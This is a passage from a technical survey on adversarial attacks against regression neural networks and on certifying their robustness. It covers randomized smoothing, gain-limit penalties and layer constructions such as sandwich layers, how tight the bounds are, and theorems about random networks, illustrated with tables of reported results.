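Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed rotation predictor at a noise level of 0.5. On the 82 images where they found a successful attack, the attack was on average 3.4 times as large as the certified budget. Smaller attacks might also have succeeded, so this ratio probably overstates the slack in the certified budget.

On two of the 100 images, however, the attack succeeded within the certified budget, in one case at only 0.39 times the budget. The formulas are proven for the exact variance and gradient, but in practice one has to estimate both from a finite number of noisy samples, so the certified budgets hold only with high confidence. Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that are only approximately correct for finite samples. They attribute the two failures to estimation error and report that the approximation is highly accurate with 10,000 samples or more,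 although they used only 5,000 in the age test.

One can also take the median of the noisy predictions instead of the mean. If the budget is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the median under attack must lie between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the predictions without an attack. This bound needs no estimate of the variance, and a few extreme predictions can't distort it. *FS-IQA* (2025) describes how researchers have used median smoothing to certify upper and lower limits for image-quality scores.

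### A test on predicting the paths of cars

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested smoothing on networks that use a car's recent path to predict where it will go. The attacker drives the car and slightly alters that path to mislead the prediction, using only movements a real car could make. Schumann and colleagues averaged 20 noisy predictions and didn't calculate certificates.

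They added noise either to the car's recorded positions or to its controls, such as acceleration. These are the average errors in metres for two prediction models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on data from German roundabouts. The noise level was 0.25 metres, and the attack could alter the path by up to 0.25 or 1 metre:

| Model | Smoothing | No attack | Attack, 0.25 m | Attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
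| Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++ | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++ | Controls | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++ | Controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT | Positions | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| ADAPT | Controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

When smoothing was also used in training, Trajectron++'s error under the weaker attack fell by about 90%, but its error without an attack tripled. For ADAPT, noise on the controls slightly reduced the error in every case, while noise on the positions more than doubled it. Too much noise could also be worse than none. When Schumann and colleagues raised the noise on Trajectron++'s controls to 1 metre without retraining, its error under the weaker attack grew from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

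Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness. Some version of smoothing did reduce the error under attack in each of their four combinations of model and data set, but the best version differed from case to case. The attacks were also weaker than the worst possible. On data from a driving simulator, the error of ADAPT with noise on the controls fell from 1.56 to 1.43 metres when the attack limit rose from 0.5 to 1 metre. Raising the limit can't reduce the worst-case error, because the attacker could still use the smaller attack.

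## Building and training networks to a gain limit, and the cost in accuracy

Most of the methods so far take a finished network and calculate how far an attack can move its predictions. If that is too far, the engineer has to train a different network. The engineer can also aim for a low gain from the start, using a penalty or a construction. A penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the network's sensitivity, which encourages a low gain but doesn't guarantee one. A construction computes the weights from other parameters so that the gain can't exceed a chosen limit, whatever values training finds for those parameters.

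### Penalising changes around the training examples

Nguyen and Raff proposed a penalty for regression in 2018. In its simplest form, training minimises

(f(x) − y)² + λ · average of (f(x + δ) − f(x))²,

where the average covers random changes δ up to a certain size. A larger λ makes the network flatter.

A regression network has to respond to its input, so moderate changes in its prediction are not penalised. For each training example, the distance to the nearest other example, times a constant, sets the largest δ. The difference between the two examples' targets sets how far the prediction may move without penalty. If a house worth $200,000 has a nearest neighbour worth $210,000, the prediction may move by up to $10,000 without penalty, but a larger movement is penalised in full.

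They tested the penalty on six tasks, using the ten-step attack described earlier. For comparison, they also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. These are the mean squared errors, with the attack in the last three columns:

| Task | No attack, no defence | No attack, stability penalty | Attack, no defence | Attack, stability penalty | Attack, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
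| House prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 25.0 | 37.3 |
| Murders | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 287 | 1,910 |
| Position of CT slices | 94.1 | 145 | 522 | 321 | 376 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.157 |
| Ship compressor | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0118 | 0.0142 |
| Ship turbine | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 | 0.0133 |

For house prices, the stability penalty halved the error under attack with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. For the CT slices, it also reduced the error under attack, but it raised the error on clean data by 54%. For murders, the error under attack fell sevenfold, mostly because the network trained with the penalty fit the data better. The attack itself raised the RMSE by 1.1 with the penalty and by 1.9 without it, a much smaller difference than the one between the errors in the table.

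On the malware task, Nguyen and Raff also combined both penalties with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. The error on clean data nearly tripled to 0.181, and the attack raised it by only 0.013, which is how a network that barely responds to its input would behave.

The stability penalty has a weakness that is easiest to see in a linear model. If δ is uniform within the ℓ∞ budget, the average in the formula equals ε²‖β‖₂²/3, so the penalty becomes ridge regression. Ribeiro and Schön found that ridge regression doesn't reliably limit ‖β‖₁, which determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction. With m equal weights, the worst attack moves the prediction √(3m) times as far as a typical random change, or about 34 times as far for the 384 inputs of the CT task.

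### Penalising the gain itself

In *CLIP*, Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) add λ times the whole network's gain to the training loss. They can't calculate the gain exactly, so they keep a set of input pairs and repeatedly move each pair in the direction that increases its ratio of output change to input change. They use the largest ratio as their estimate of the gain.

If training finds the true minimum, a stronger penalty provably never raises the gain or lowers the training loss. Let R₁ and L₁ be the training loss and gain of the best network for penalty weight λ₁, and R₂ and L₂ those for a larger weight λ₂.

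1. The first network is the best one for λ₁, so R₁ + λ₁L₁ ≤ R₂ + λ₁L₂.
2. The second is the best one for λ₂, so R₂ + λ₂L₂ ≤ R₁ + λ₂L₁.
3. Adding the two gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(L₂ − L₁) ≤ 0, so L₂ ≤ L₁. The first inequality then gives R₁ ≤ R₂.

Suppose the true answer is 5x, x is uniform on [−1, 1], and the model is Lx. The average squared error is (5 − L)²/3, and the gain that minimizes the sum of this error and the penalty λL is 5 − 1.5λ. A penalty of λ = 1 lowers the gain to 3.5 and raises the error from 0 to 0.75. When λ is about 3.33 or higher, the model predicts 0 for every input.

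In a regression test, Bungert and colleagues fitted ½·max(0, |x| − 3) to 100 noisy examples with wide gaps between them. Without the penalty, the network's predictions oscillated strongly in the gaps. With λ = 10 they were too smooth, and with smaller values they approached the true function. The researchers showed this only in plots and didn't attack these networks. Even λ = 10⁻¹⁰ gave a smooth curve, probably because that run started from a network already trained with a stronger penalty.

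CLIP can't provide a certificate, because a search over pairs can miss the steepest one. Kuang and colleagues instead penalise the product of spectral norms, which is a true upper limit on the gain. They periodically multiply the penalty's strength by the current product divided by the desired limit, so the strength grows while the product is above that limit and shrinks while it is below.

They combine this with an activation that replaces each number v with the pair (cos v, sin v). A small change in v moves the pair the same distance along a circle, so the activation never flattens out. This removes one reason the product overstates the gain.

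### Layers that can't amplify

The simplest constructions make each layer nonexpansive. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, describe several ways to turn an unrestricted matrix V into weights W with a spectral norm of at most 1:

- Spectral normalisation divides V by its spectral norm.
- Orthogonal layers use a formula that always yields a matrix that preserves lengths. One such formula is the matrix exponential of V − Vᵀ, which in two dimensions is a rotation.
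- Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of V by a number calculated from its overlap with the other columns, which is cheaper.

The engineer can then multiply the output by L to allow a gain of L.

These constructions rule out many networks whose gain is within the limit. Bungert and colleagues mention the absolute value, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its gain is 1, but the two layers that compute it each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. No other weights give a smaller product, because some hidden units have to produce the slope of 1 on the right and different ones the slope of −1 on the left. If the product is limited to 1, a network with one hidden ReLU layer can produce at most ½|x|.

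### A construction that matches LipSDP

LipSDP's matrix inequality gives the absolute value its exact gain of 1. Engineers could already enforce this inequality during training, but only with extra calculations that became a bottleneck at around 1,000 hidden units. Wang and Manchester found a formula whose weights satisfy it automatically. Their sandwich layer turns its input h into

√2·AᵀΨσ(√2·ΨⁱBh + b), where Ψⁱ is the inverse of Ψ.

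Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which rescales the hidden units, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The Cayley transform produces A and B from unrestricted matrices, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network.

The layer is nonexpansive for any activation with slopes between 0 and 1. To see this, let d be the difference between two inputs, q the corresponding difference between the activation's outputs, and r = Ψq.

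1. The output difference is √2·Aᵀr. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, its squared length is 2‖r‖² − 2‖Bᵀr‖².
2. The slope restriction, weighted by the squared entries of Ψ, gives ‖r‖² ≤ √2·(Bᵀr)·d.
3. With u = √2·Bᵀr, the squared length is therefore at most 2u·d − ‖u‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d − u‖², which never exceeds ‖d‖².

Wang and Manchester also prove the converse, that every network satisfying LipSDP's inequality for a given limit can be written in this form. The construction therefore excludes no network that LipSDP could certify, although it does exclude some networks whose true gain is below that limit.

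### How much of the limit the networks use

To test the construction, Wang and Manchester fitted networks with eight hidden layers to a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1. A good fit needs steep slopes at the jumps, so training pushes the gain towards the limit. They then searched for the largest gain that each network reached. The table lists these gains, along with those for SLL, a type of residual layer that is nonexpansive by design:

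| Construction | Gain reached, limit 1 | Gain reached, limit 5 | Gain reached, limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 0.77 | 2.26 | 4.79 |
| Orthogonal | 0.74 | 3.64 | 6.45 |
| SLL | 1.00 | 4.53 | 6.79 |
| Sandwich | 1.00 | 4.97 | 9.40 |

With a limit of 10, the sandwich network reached a gain of 9.4, so the certified limit is at most 1.06 times the network's true gain. The product of spectral norms would have been a poor estimate of the gain, since it was 65.9 for the sandwich network with a limit of 1.

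A network that doesn't use all the gain it is allowed loses accuracy. The best approximation to a jump by a function with gain L is a straight ramp of width 1/L centred on the jump. This square wave has three jumps between x = −2 and x = 2, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 1/(16L). That is 0.00625 for a gain of 10 and 0.013 for the gain of 4.8 that the AOL network reached.

Image classifiers showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, networks with about 3 million parameters and a gain limit of 2 reached 30.4% accuracy with AOL, 48.7% with orthogonal layers and 54.2% with sandwich layers.

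A tight certificate doesn't guarantee a good fit, however. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then predict every pixel from them. They compared several nonexpansive networks with principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. These are the mean squared errors in thousandths:

| Method | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
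| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| Product penalty, ReLU | 37.87 | 19.09 | 6.02 |
| Product penalty, cosine and sine | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

Sandwich layers can imitate PCA on these images, because large biases can keep every ReLU on. Their higher error must therefore come from training, not the gain limit. The networks are nonexpansive only in a norm learned from the data, so their ℓ2 gain may exceed 1.

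### When a lower gain helps and when it hurts

The attacked loss is the clean loss plus the loss rise. Lowering the gain reduces the limit on the loss rise, but below some point it increases the clean loss.

Take the target 5x and the model Lx again, with L at most 5. The residual at x has size (5 − L)|x| and the attack adds Lε, so the average attacked loss is

(5 − L)²/3 + (5 − L)Lε + L²ε².

This uses the average of |x|, which is ½, and the average of x², which is ⅓. For two attack budgets, the formula gives:

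| L | Clean loss | Attacked loss, ε = 0.1 | Attacked loss, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.02 | 8.17 |
| 1.79 | 3.44 | 4.05 | 8.04 |
| 0 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |

With an attack budget of 0.1, the best gain is 5, the same as the target's. Lowering the gain to 3 makes the loss under attack eight times as large, even though an attack moves the prediction 40% less. With a budget of 0.6, the best gain is about 1.8.

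The switch happens at ε = ½. If we lower L from 5 by a small amount h, the residual at x grows by h|x| and the attack's effect shrinks by hε. On average, the attacked residual changes by h(½ − ε), so lowering L helps only when ε is above ½. A gain above 5 is never better, because it increases both the residual and the effect of the attack. At ε = ⅔ the best gain reaches 0, and the model's output no longer depends on its input.

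A budget of 0.5 is as large as the average input, so attacks of this size can erase most of the information in x. For smaller budgets, a gain limit equal to the target's gain loses no accuracy in this example. The adversarially trained linear models of Ribeiro and colleagues similarly keep their perfect fit until the budget passes a threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) derives lower bounds on this threshold and reports that the actual threshold is often higher.

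### Noisy targets remove the threshold

The threshold exists only because the model can fit the data perfectly. Suppose that random noise raises or lowers each target by 1, with equal probability. The residuals are then never all zero, and the loss rise includes the term 2|e|Lε. For small budgets, the best gain becomes

(5 − 3ε)/(1 + 3ε²).

With a budget of 0.1, the best gain is 4.56, which gives an attacked loss of 2.18, compared with 2.25 for a gain of 5. Any positive budget now lowers the best gain below 5. More data wouldn't change this, because the formula already averages over all possible inputs and noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a related result. For linear models with fewer weights than examples, adversarial training is equivalent under certain conditions to ridge regression or the lasso, both of which shrink the weights.

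*Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) shows that flexible models can have the same problem. For some target functions, noise distributions and attack budgets, the average squared error after adversarial training stays above a fixed positive number with probability at least one half, however many training examples there are.

Imaizumi solves this by changing the target along with the input. The method first estimates the true function, for instance by averaging the targets of the nearest examples. During training, it compares the prediction at each attacked input with the estimate at that input. The true function then has almost no attacked loss, so training no longer favours a lower gain. With enough data and a suitable network, the largest error over all inputs shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

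The bound on this error contains the factor ε⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. For a training budget of 0.1 and 10 inputs, this factor is 10 billion, so the guarantee may require enormous data sets. The method is also designed for accuracy everywhere rather than a small rise in loss. In the example, it would restore the gain of 5, so an attack that leaves the true answer unchanged could still move the prediction by 5ε.

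### How well any method can do

Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, study the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee under attack. Up to constant factors, it is the sum of the best achievable error without attacks and the largest amount by which an attack can change the true function's value. More data reduces only the first part. For example, if the true function can have a gain of up to 5, the second part is 0.5 for an attack budget of 0.1. Peng and Yang later extended the analysis to average errors and found a method that comes close to the best rate without knowing in advance how smooth the true function is.

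Two papers from 2026 show how to learn a function while guaranteeing its gain. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, give a formula that needs no iterative training:

1. Choose some of the examples as reference points and average the targets of other examples near each one, which removes most of the noise.
2. At a new input, calculate the highest and lowest values that a function with gain L could take there if it passed through all these averages.
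3. Predict the midpoint.

The resulting function always has a gain of at most L, but it can reach L even when a smaller gain would fit the data. For example, if the averages are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and L = 5, the prediction stays at 0 until x = 0.4, rises to 1 at x = 0.6 and stays there. Setting L too high therefore makes the steps steeper than necessary. If L is the true gain, the largest error shrinks to zero as the data grow. For inputs in a cube, a ReLU network can reproduce the formula exactly, with a number of nonzero weights proportional to the number of examples.

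Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, consider data that no low-gain function fits well. Their method returns a function whose gain never exceeds the limit and whose absolute or squared loss is at most η above that of the best function within the limit. A low average loss wouldn't ensure that the gain stays within the limit, because a predictor can be accurate on almost all inputs and still be extremely steep in a rare region.

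The method first fits a polynomial while bounding the average amount by which its slope exceeds the allowed limit. It then smooths and clips the polynomial, and corrects the remaining steep regions by sampling around each input. The method assumes normally distributed inputs and a known limit on the variance of the targets. For a fixed η, its running time is a fixed power of the number of inputs, but the exponent grows quickly as η shrinks. The paper proves that efficient learning is possible in principle but includes no experiments.

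### Stable networks that training misses

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that for some classification problems, every ReLU network of a fixed size either misclassifies some of the data or changes its answer on some of it after an arbitrarily small attack. Stable and accurate networks of a different size exist for the same data, but adversarial training can't find them if the engineer fixes the size beforehand.

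For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the theorem requires about a million examples, times an unspecified constant, to guarantee a single unstable example. The stable network is guaranteed to withstand only tiny attacks, because doubling the number of examples divides the guaranteed attack size by 16.

The result doesn't carry over directly to regression with a limited gain, because the target in these classification problems jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no finite gain. If the true function has a finite gain, Hong and colleagues' formula gives a stable and accurate predictor, though the network that reproduces it also grows with the data.

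### Enforced limits in larger networks

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how far training can lower the gain without losing accuracy. Two of their CIFAR-10 image classifiers reached 45% accuracy on clean data, one with an upper limit of 15.2 on its gain and the other with a limit of 7,618.8. The network with the lower limit kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger.

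These limits use the root mean square of the entries instead of the ℓ2 norm. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the equivalent ℓ2 limits are about 0.87 and 435. Both are products of layer norms, so the true gains may be closer together. The networks are classifiers, so equal accuracy doesn't mean equal loss. The network with the lower limit gave the correct category a lower probability on clean images, and in regression such a difference could mean a larger error.

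Newhouse and colleagues also trained the two networks differently. They trained the one with the lower limit using Muon, an optimiser whose weight updates have a limited spectral norm, and capped the singular values of its weights. They trained the other using AdamW, a more common optimiser, with ordinary weight decay. Across 2,400 training runs, networks trained with Muon generally had a lower loss for the same gain limit. The optimiser may therefore account for some of the apparent loss of accuracy from a gain limit.

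The gain of transformers, the networks behind language models, is harder to limit. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that standard attention, the part that relates words to each other, has no finite gain when its inputs are unbounded. Newhouse and colleagues changed how attention scales its inputs, removed the normalisation layers and limited the weights throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a gain of at most 10 predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) with 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted one.

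Matching that accuracy required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as much text. A limit this large is useless as a guarantee, but the actual gain may be far lower. On one large batch of text, the largest activation in this transformer was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted one.

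## When the bound is tight and when it is loose

A certified limit like the transformer's can far exceed the true worst case because it combines several inequalities, each of which can add slack. Such a limit is tight only if all the inequalities hold with equality for the same attack.

### The chain of inequalities

For a network with one output and squared loss, the loss rise satisfies

2eΔ + Δ² ≤ 2|e||Δ| + Δ²,

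and the change Δ in the prediction satisfies

|Δ| ≤ Lₓε ≤ Lε ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ε,

where Lₓ is the local gain within the attack budget around the input x. Each step has its own condition for equality:

- 2eΔ equals 2|e||Δ| if the prediction moves away from the target, or if the residual is zero.
- |Δ| equals Lₓε if the network keeps its steepest local slope all the way from x to x + δ.
- Lₓ equals L if the steepest region of the whole network lies within the budget of x.
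- L equals the product of spectral norms if some input difference meets every layer in the direction which that layer stretches most, and every unit that carries it has a slope of 1.

Tanh has a slope of 1 only at zero, so an attack on a tanh network can come close to the bound if the budget is tiny, but it can never reach it.

The small network shows how the condition on the residual can fail. At (0, −1) the prediction is 0, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 can raise it to 0.1 but can't lower it. If the target is −0.5, the squared loss can rise by 0.11, the most that a local gain of 1 allows. If the target is 0.5, the attack can only move the prediction closer to the target, so the loss can't rise, even though the certificate is the same as in the first case.

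Converting a certificate from one norm to another can also loosen the bound. Multiplying an ℓ2 gain by √m to cover ℓ∞ attacks is exact only if the steepest direction changes every input by the same amount. The small network meets this condition at (1, 1), where its gradient is (1, 1). At (−1, 1), the gradient is (0, 1) and the local gain is 1 in both norms, but the conversion gives 1.414.

Under randomized smoothing, the bound's tightness depends instead on the size of the attack budget relative to the noise. Zhang and Frank derive the function that an attack would shift most for a given variance of the noisy predictions, and it grows exponentially in the direction of the attack. When the budget is much smaller than the noise, this exponential is nearly a straight line, so a linear predictor almost reaches the bound. For larger budgets it curves steeply upwards, and a network with a limited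 output range can't match it, so the bound is loose for such a network.

### An input with one unit switched off

At (−1, 1), the first hidden unit of the small network receives −2. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can raise this only to −1.8, so the unit stays off. The prediction is 1, and we again take a residual of 0.5. The best attack is (0, 0.1), which raises the prediction to 1.1 and the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.36, so the true rise in loss is 0.11.

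| Gain used in the formula | Value | Limit on the loss rise | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True local gain | 1 | 0.110 | |
| True global gain | 1.414 | 0.161 | 0.051 |
| Averaged bound | 2.769 | 0.354 | 0.192 |
| Product of spectral norms | 4.123 | 0.582 | 0.229 |

The product overstates the loss rise by 0.472. About 11% of this comes from using the global gain, because the nearest input that switches on both hidden units is ten times as far away as the attack can reach. The other 89% comes from the mismatch between the directions that the two layers stretch most. The averaged bound removes about half of the error from this mismatch.

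This split depends on the order of the steps. Avant and Morgansen's local method also multiplies the norms of the layers, but it gives exactly 1 here because it first deletes the unit that stays off. That leaves only one path through the network, so there is no mismatch.

A loose limit on the gain loosens the limit on squared loss more than the limit on absolute loss. If the limit on the gain is s times too large, so is the limit on the rise in absolute loss, but the limit on the rise in squared loss is too large by a factor between s and s². At (−1, 1), the product is 4.1 times the local gain. The limit on the rise in squared loss is then 4.4 times too large for a residual of 2, 5.3 times for a residual of 0.5, and 17 times for a perfect prediction. A tight limit on the gain therefore matters most for examples that the network already fits well.

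### Regression with several outputs

Some regression networks predict several numbers at once, such as the temperature at many places. The residual e and the change Δ are then vectors, and the squared loss summed over the outputs rises by

2e·Δ + ‖Δ‖² ≤ 2‖e‖Lε + L²ε².

With several outputs, the bound is tight only if the residual lines up with the output direction in which the network amplifies perturbations most. Even a linear model may not meet this condition, although its bound is exact with one output.

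A model that triples its first input and passes the second through unchanged has a gain of 3. With a budget of 0.1 and a residual of length 0.5, the limit on the loss rise is 0.39. The attack (0.1, 0) reaches this limit if the residual is (0.5, 0). If the residual is (0, 0.5), changing the first input moves the output farther, but changing the second adds to the existing error. The best attack is then roughly (0.078, 0.063), which raises the loss by only 0.121, so the limit is about 3.2 times the actual rise.

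Bounding the two terms separately gives a tighter limit. Adding a final layer with weights e to the network gives a single-output network that computes e·f(x). If this new network has gain Lₑ, the loss rises by at most 2Lₑε + L²ε². For the residual (0, 0.5), Lₑ is 0.5 and the limit falls from 0.39 to 0.19. Any method for bounding a gain works for Lₑ, but the calculation has to be repeated for every residual.

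*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) considers a similar problem for networks that replace slow simulations of heat and fluid flow in nuclear reactors. The attacker may change k of the inputs by up to ε each. Let sᵢ be the length of the output change per unit change in input i. In a linear approximation, the output moves by at most

ε(s₁ + … + s_k).

The bound is exact if all k inputs push the output in parallel directions, as they always do when there is only one output. If the directions are perpendicular, the output moves by ε√(s₁² + … + s_k²). For four equally sensitive inputs, that is half the bound.

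The paper also gives a lower limit on what the attacker can achieve, but it subtracts an unnecessary term for the overlap between the directions. If we average the squared movement over all choices of sign for the k changes, the overlap terms cancel, so at least one choice moves the output by ε√(s₁² + … + s_k²) or more. The upper limit is therefore at most √k times too large. Both limits describe the linear approximation, so neither is guaranteed to hold for the network itself.

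### How to measure slack

The true worst-case error is usually unknown, so researchers compare the certified bound with the largest error that an attack finds. Because a stronger attack may exist, the ratio of the bound to that error is only an upper limit on how loose the bound is.

Attacks can be very weak. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) lists the results of two attacks against the same forecasting model with the same type of detector. For daily births in the US, the mean absolute error without an attack was 379.1. PGD left it almost unchanged at 379.5, but another attack, DDA, raised it to 922.4. On river flows, the error under PGD was 8.89, lower than the 10.62 listed without an attack. An attacker can always choose to do nothing, so this can't be the worst case. (The attacks aim to maximise squared error, which may explain part of the discrepancy.)

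The choice of attack can also favour one network over another. *StablePDENet* (2026) compares three networks that solve differential equations. It designs the attack against the undefended network and tests all three on the same altered inputs. This attack is probably not the worst one for the other two, so the comparison may make the defended networks look more robust than they are.

For small networks, exact solvers remove the doubt. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, describe the standard way to write a ReLU network as an integer program. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program adds a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and requires the unit's output q to satisfy

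q ≥ 0, q ≥ z, q ≤ ub and q ≤ z − l(1 − b).

These conditions force q to equal z when b = 1 and 0 when b = 0. The solver then searches over all permitted inputs and all values of b. For a regression network with one output, two runs are enough, one for the highest prediction within the budget and one for the lowest, because every convex loss is largest at one of these extremes. Each uncertain unit adds another variable, so Giraud and colleagues consider exact methods practical only for networks of moderate size.

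A simple attack is sometimes provably close to the worst case. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activations. They prove that a single step along the gradient usually flips the sign of the output, and that this step is about as short as possible. For regression, their proof implies that such a step moves the output at least half as far as the worst attack of the same size. The gradient changes by at most a third of its length within the relevant distance, so the step moves the output by at least two thirds of the gradient's length times the distance, and no attack of that size can move it by more than four thirds of that product.

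### Measurements in trained networks

In *Some Fundamental Aspects About Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked a lower and an upper limit on the gain throughout training. The lower limit is the steepest slope at any training example, and the upper limit is the product of the layers' gains. Most of their networks were classifiers, but they report that the limits grew similarly in networks trained on squared error.

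Slack depends on the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit. In a network with hidden layers of 256 units, training multiplied the lower limit by 63 and the upper limit by 66, so the ratio barely changed. With 65,536 units per layer, the factors were 40 and 10, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value. Khromov and Singh describe the two limits as drifting apart, which is true of the difference between them but not of their ratio.

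In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both limits on the gain rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell. The error on test images followed the same pattern. A wider network therefore doesn't necessarily have a higher gain.

To find out which limit is closer to the truth, Khromov and Singh trained a classifier with only two inputs and measured its slope at a million points:

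| Measurement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Steepest slope at a training example | 135.8 |
| Steepest slope at a million points | 144.2 |
| Product of the layers' gains | 389.1 |

The product was at most 2.7 times the true gain in the sampled region. The steepest slope at a training example was within 6% of the steepest slope found, probably because a classifier is steepest near its decision boundary, where some training examples lie. A regression network has no such boundary, so its steepest region may be farther from the data.

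In ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier, the two limits were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper limit was already around 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower limit is again closer to the gain that matters for realistic inputs. They tested a related network, ResNet18, on a million new inputs made by mixing the thousand images with the steepest slopes, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower limit only slightly.

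This is good evidence that almost all of the gap is slack, at least near the data. But as with CLEVER, sampling can't replace a certificate. Even calculating the lower limit once for all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take almost as much compute as training the network.

### Theorems for random networks

Mathematicians can compare the true gain with the limits more precisely before training, when a network's weights are random. ReLU networks usually use He initialization, which scales the weights so that each layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. The theorems below use a variant that also makes the output weights larger.

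In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) prove that for a random network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the gain is very likely to lie between 0.18√d and a constant times √d. The constants don't depend on the width or the biases. For deeper networks, the lower limit is still proportional to √d, but the upper limit contains a factor of 3√2 for each hidden layer. With ten hidden layers, these factors multiply to about 1.9 million.

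Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, show that the exponential factor was a weakness of the earlier proof. For wide networks without biases, the true gain is proportional to

√(d·ln(eL)),

up to constant factors. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this formula by a factor of 1.8.

The product of spectral norms grows far faster. A large square weight matrix from this initialization has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so nine more hidden layers multiply the product by about 11,600. Almost all of this growth is slack, because random layers generally don't meet the conditions for equality. The directions that consecutive layers stretch most have no particular relation to each other, and ReLU removes about half of the squared length on average. A typical difference therefore keeps its length from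 layer to layer, although each weight matrix could almost triple it.

The theorem requires widths at least proportional to d·L⁶·ln(eL). For ten hidden layers, this is 3.3 million times the number of inputs, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem also describes untrained networks, and training can multiply the gain by 40 or more, according to measurements by Khromov and Singh.

With biases, the proved limits are farther apart. For common bias distributions, the upper limit grows with √L and with the square root of the logarithm of the width, while the lower limit stays the same. Dirksen and colleagues also show that removing the biases from a ReLU network never raises its gain. Very far from the origin, the biases are negligible compared with the other values in the network, so its slopes are almost the same as they would be without biases. The inputs that determine the global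 gain can therefore lie far beyond any realistic data.

The results also cover other attack norms. In these random networks, the gain against ℓ∞ attacks is √d times the ℓ2 gain, up to a constant. Converting an ℓ2 limit to an ℓ∞ limit also multiplies it by √d, so the conversion loosens the limit by at most a constant factor.

Against ℓ1 attacks, the gap between local and global gain is much larger. The gradient at a typical input behaves like a list of d independent normal random numbers, and the local ℓ1 gain is the size of its largest entry, which is about 4 when d = 10,000. The global ℓ1 gain is at least of order √d, or 100, because some other input has a far steeper slope along a single coordinate.

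### Average sensitivity

A certificate can also look loose when it is compared with the effect of random input changes. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) study perturbation stability, a linear estimate of the average size of the output change when a random point within distance ε replaces the input. They chose an average on the grounds that the gain describes only the extreme case.

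When a network has many inputs, random changes do far less harm than the worst ones, as we saw with the stability penalty. If an engineer used random noise to test a perfectly tight certificate for a network with 784 inputs and one output, the certificate would appear about 35 times too large.

Zhu and colleagues derive upper limits on perturbation stability for networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. For He initialization and one output, the limit divided by ε is proportional to

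√(L³m/d)·e^(−m/L³) + √(1/d),

where m is the width and L the number of layers. The first term rises with width until m = L³/2, which is 500 units for ten layers, and then falls towards zero. The second term remains. It is about √d times smaller than the worst-case gain that Geuchen and colleagues' theorem implies for one hidden layer with the same scaling.

With LeCun initialization, which uses smaller weights, each additional layer multiplies the whole limit by 0.71. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness in this case. But as with contractive layers, the smaller weights also shrink the differences between ordinary inputs. All these formulas are upper limits with unspecified constants, so they don't show that the actual sensitivity peaks at a width of L³/2.

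### Attacked and certified results in regression

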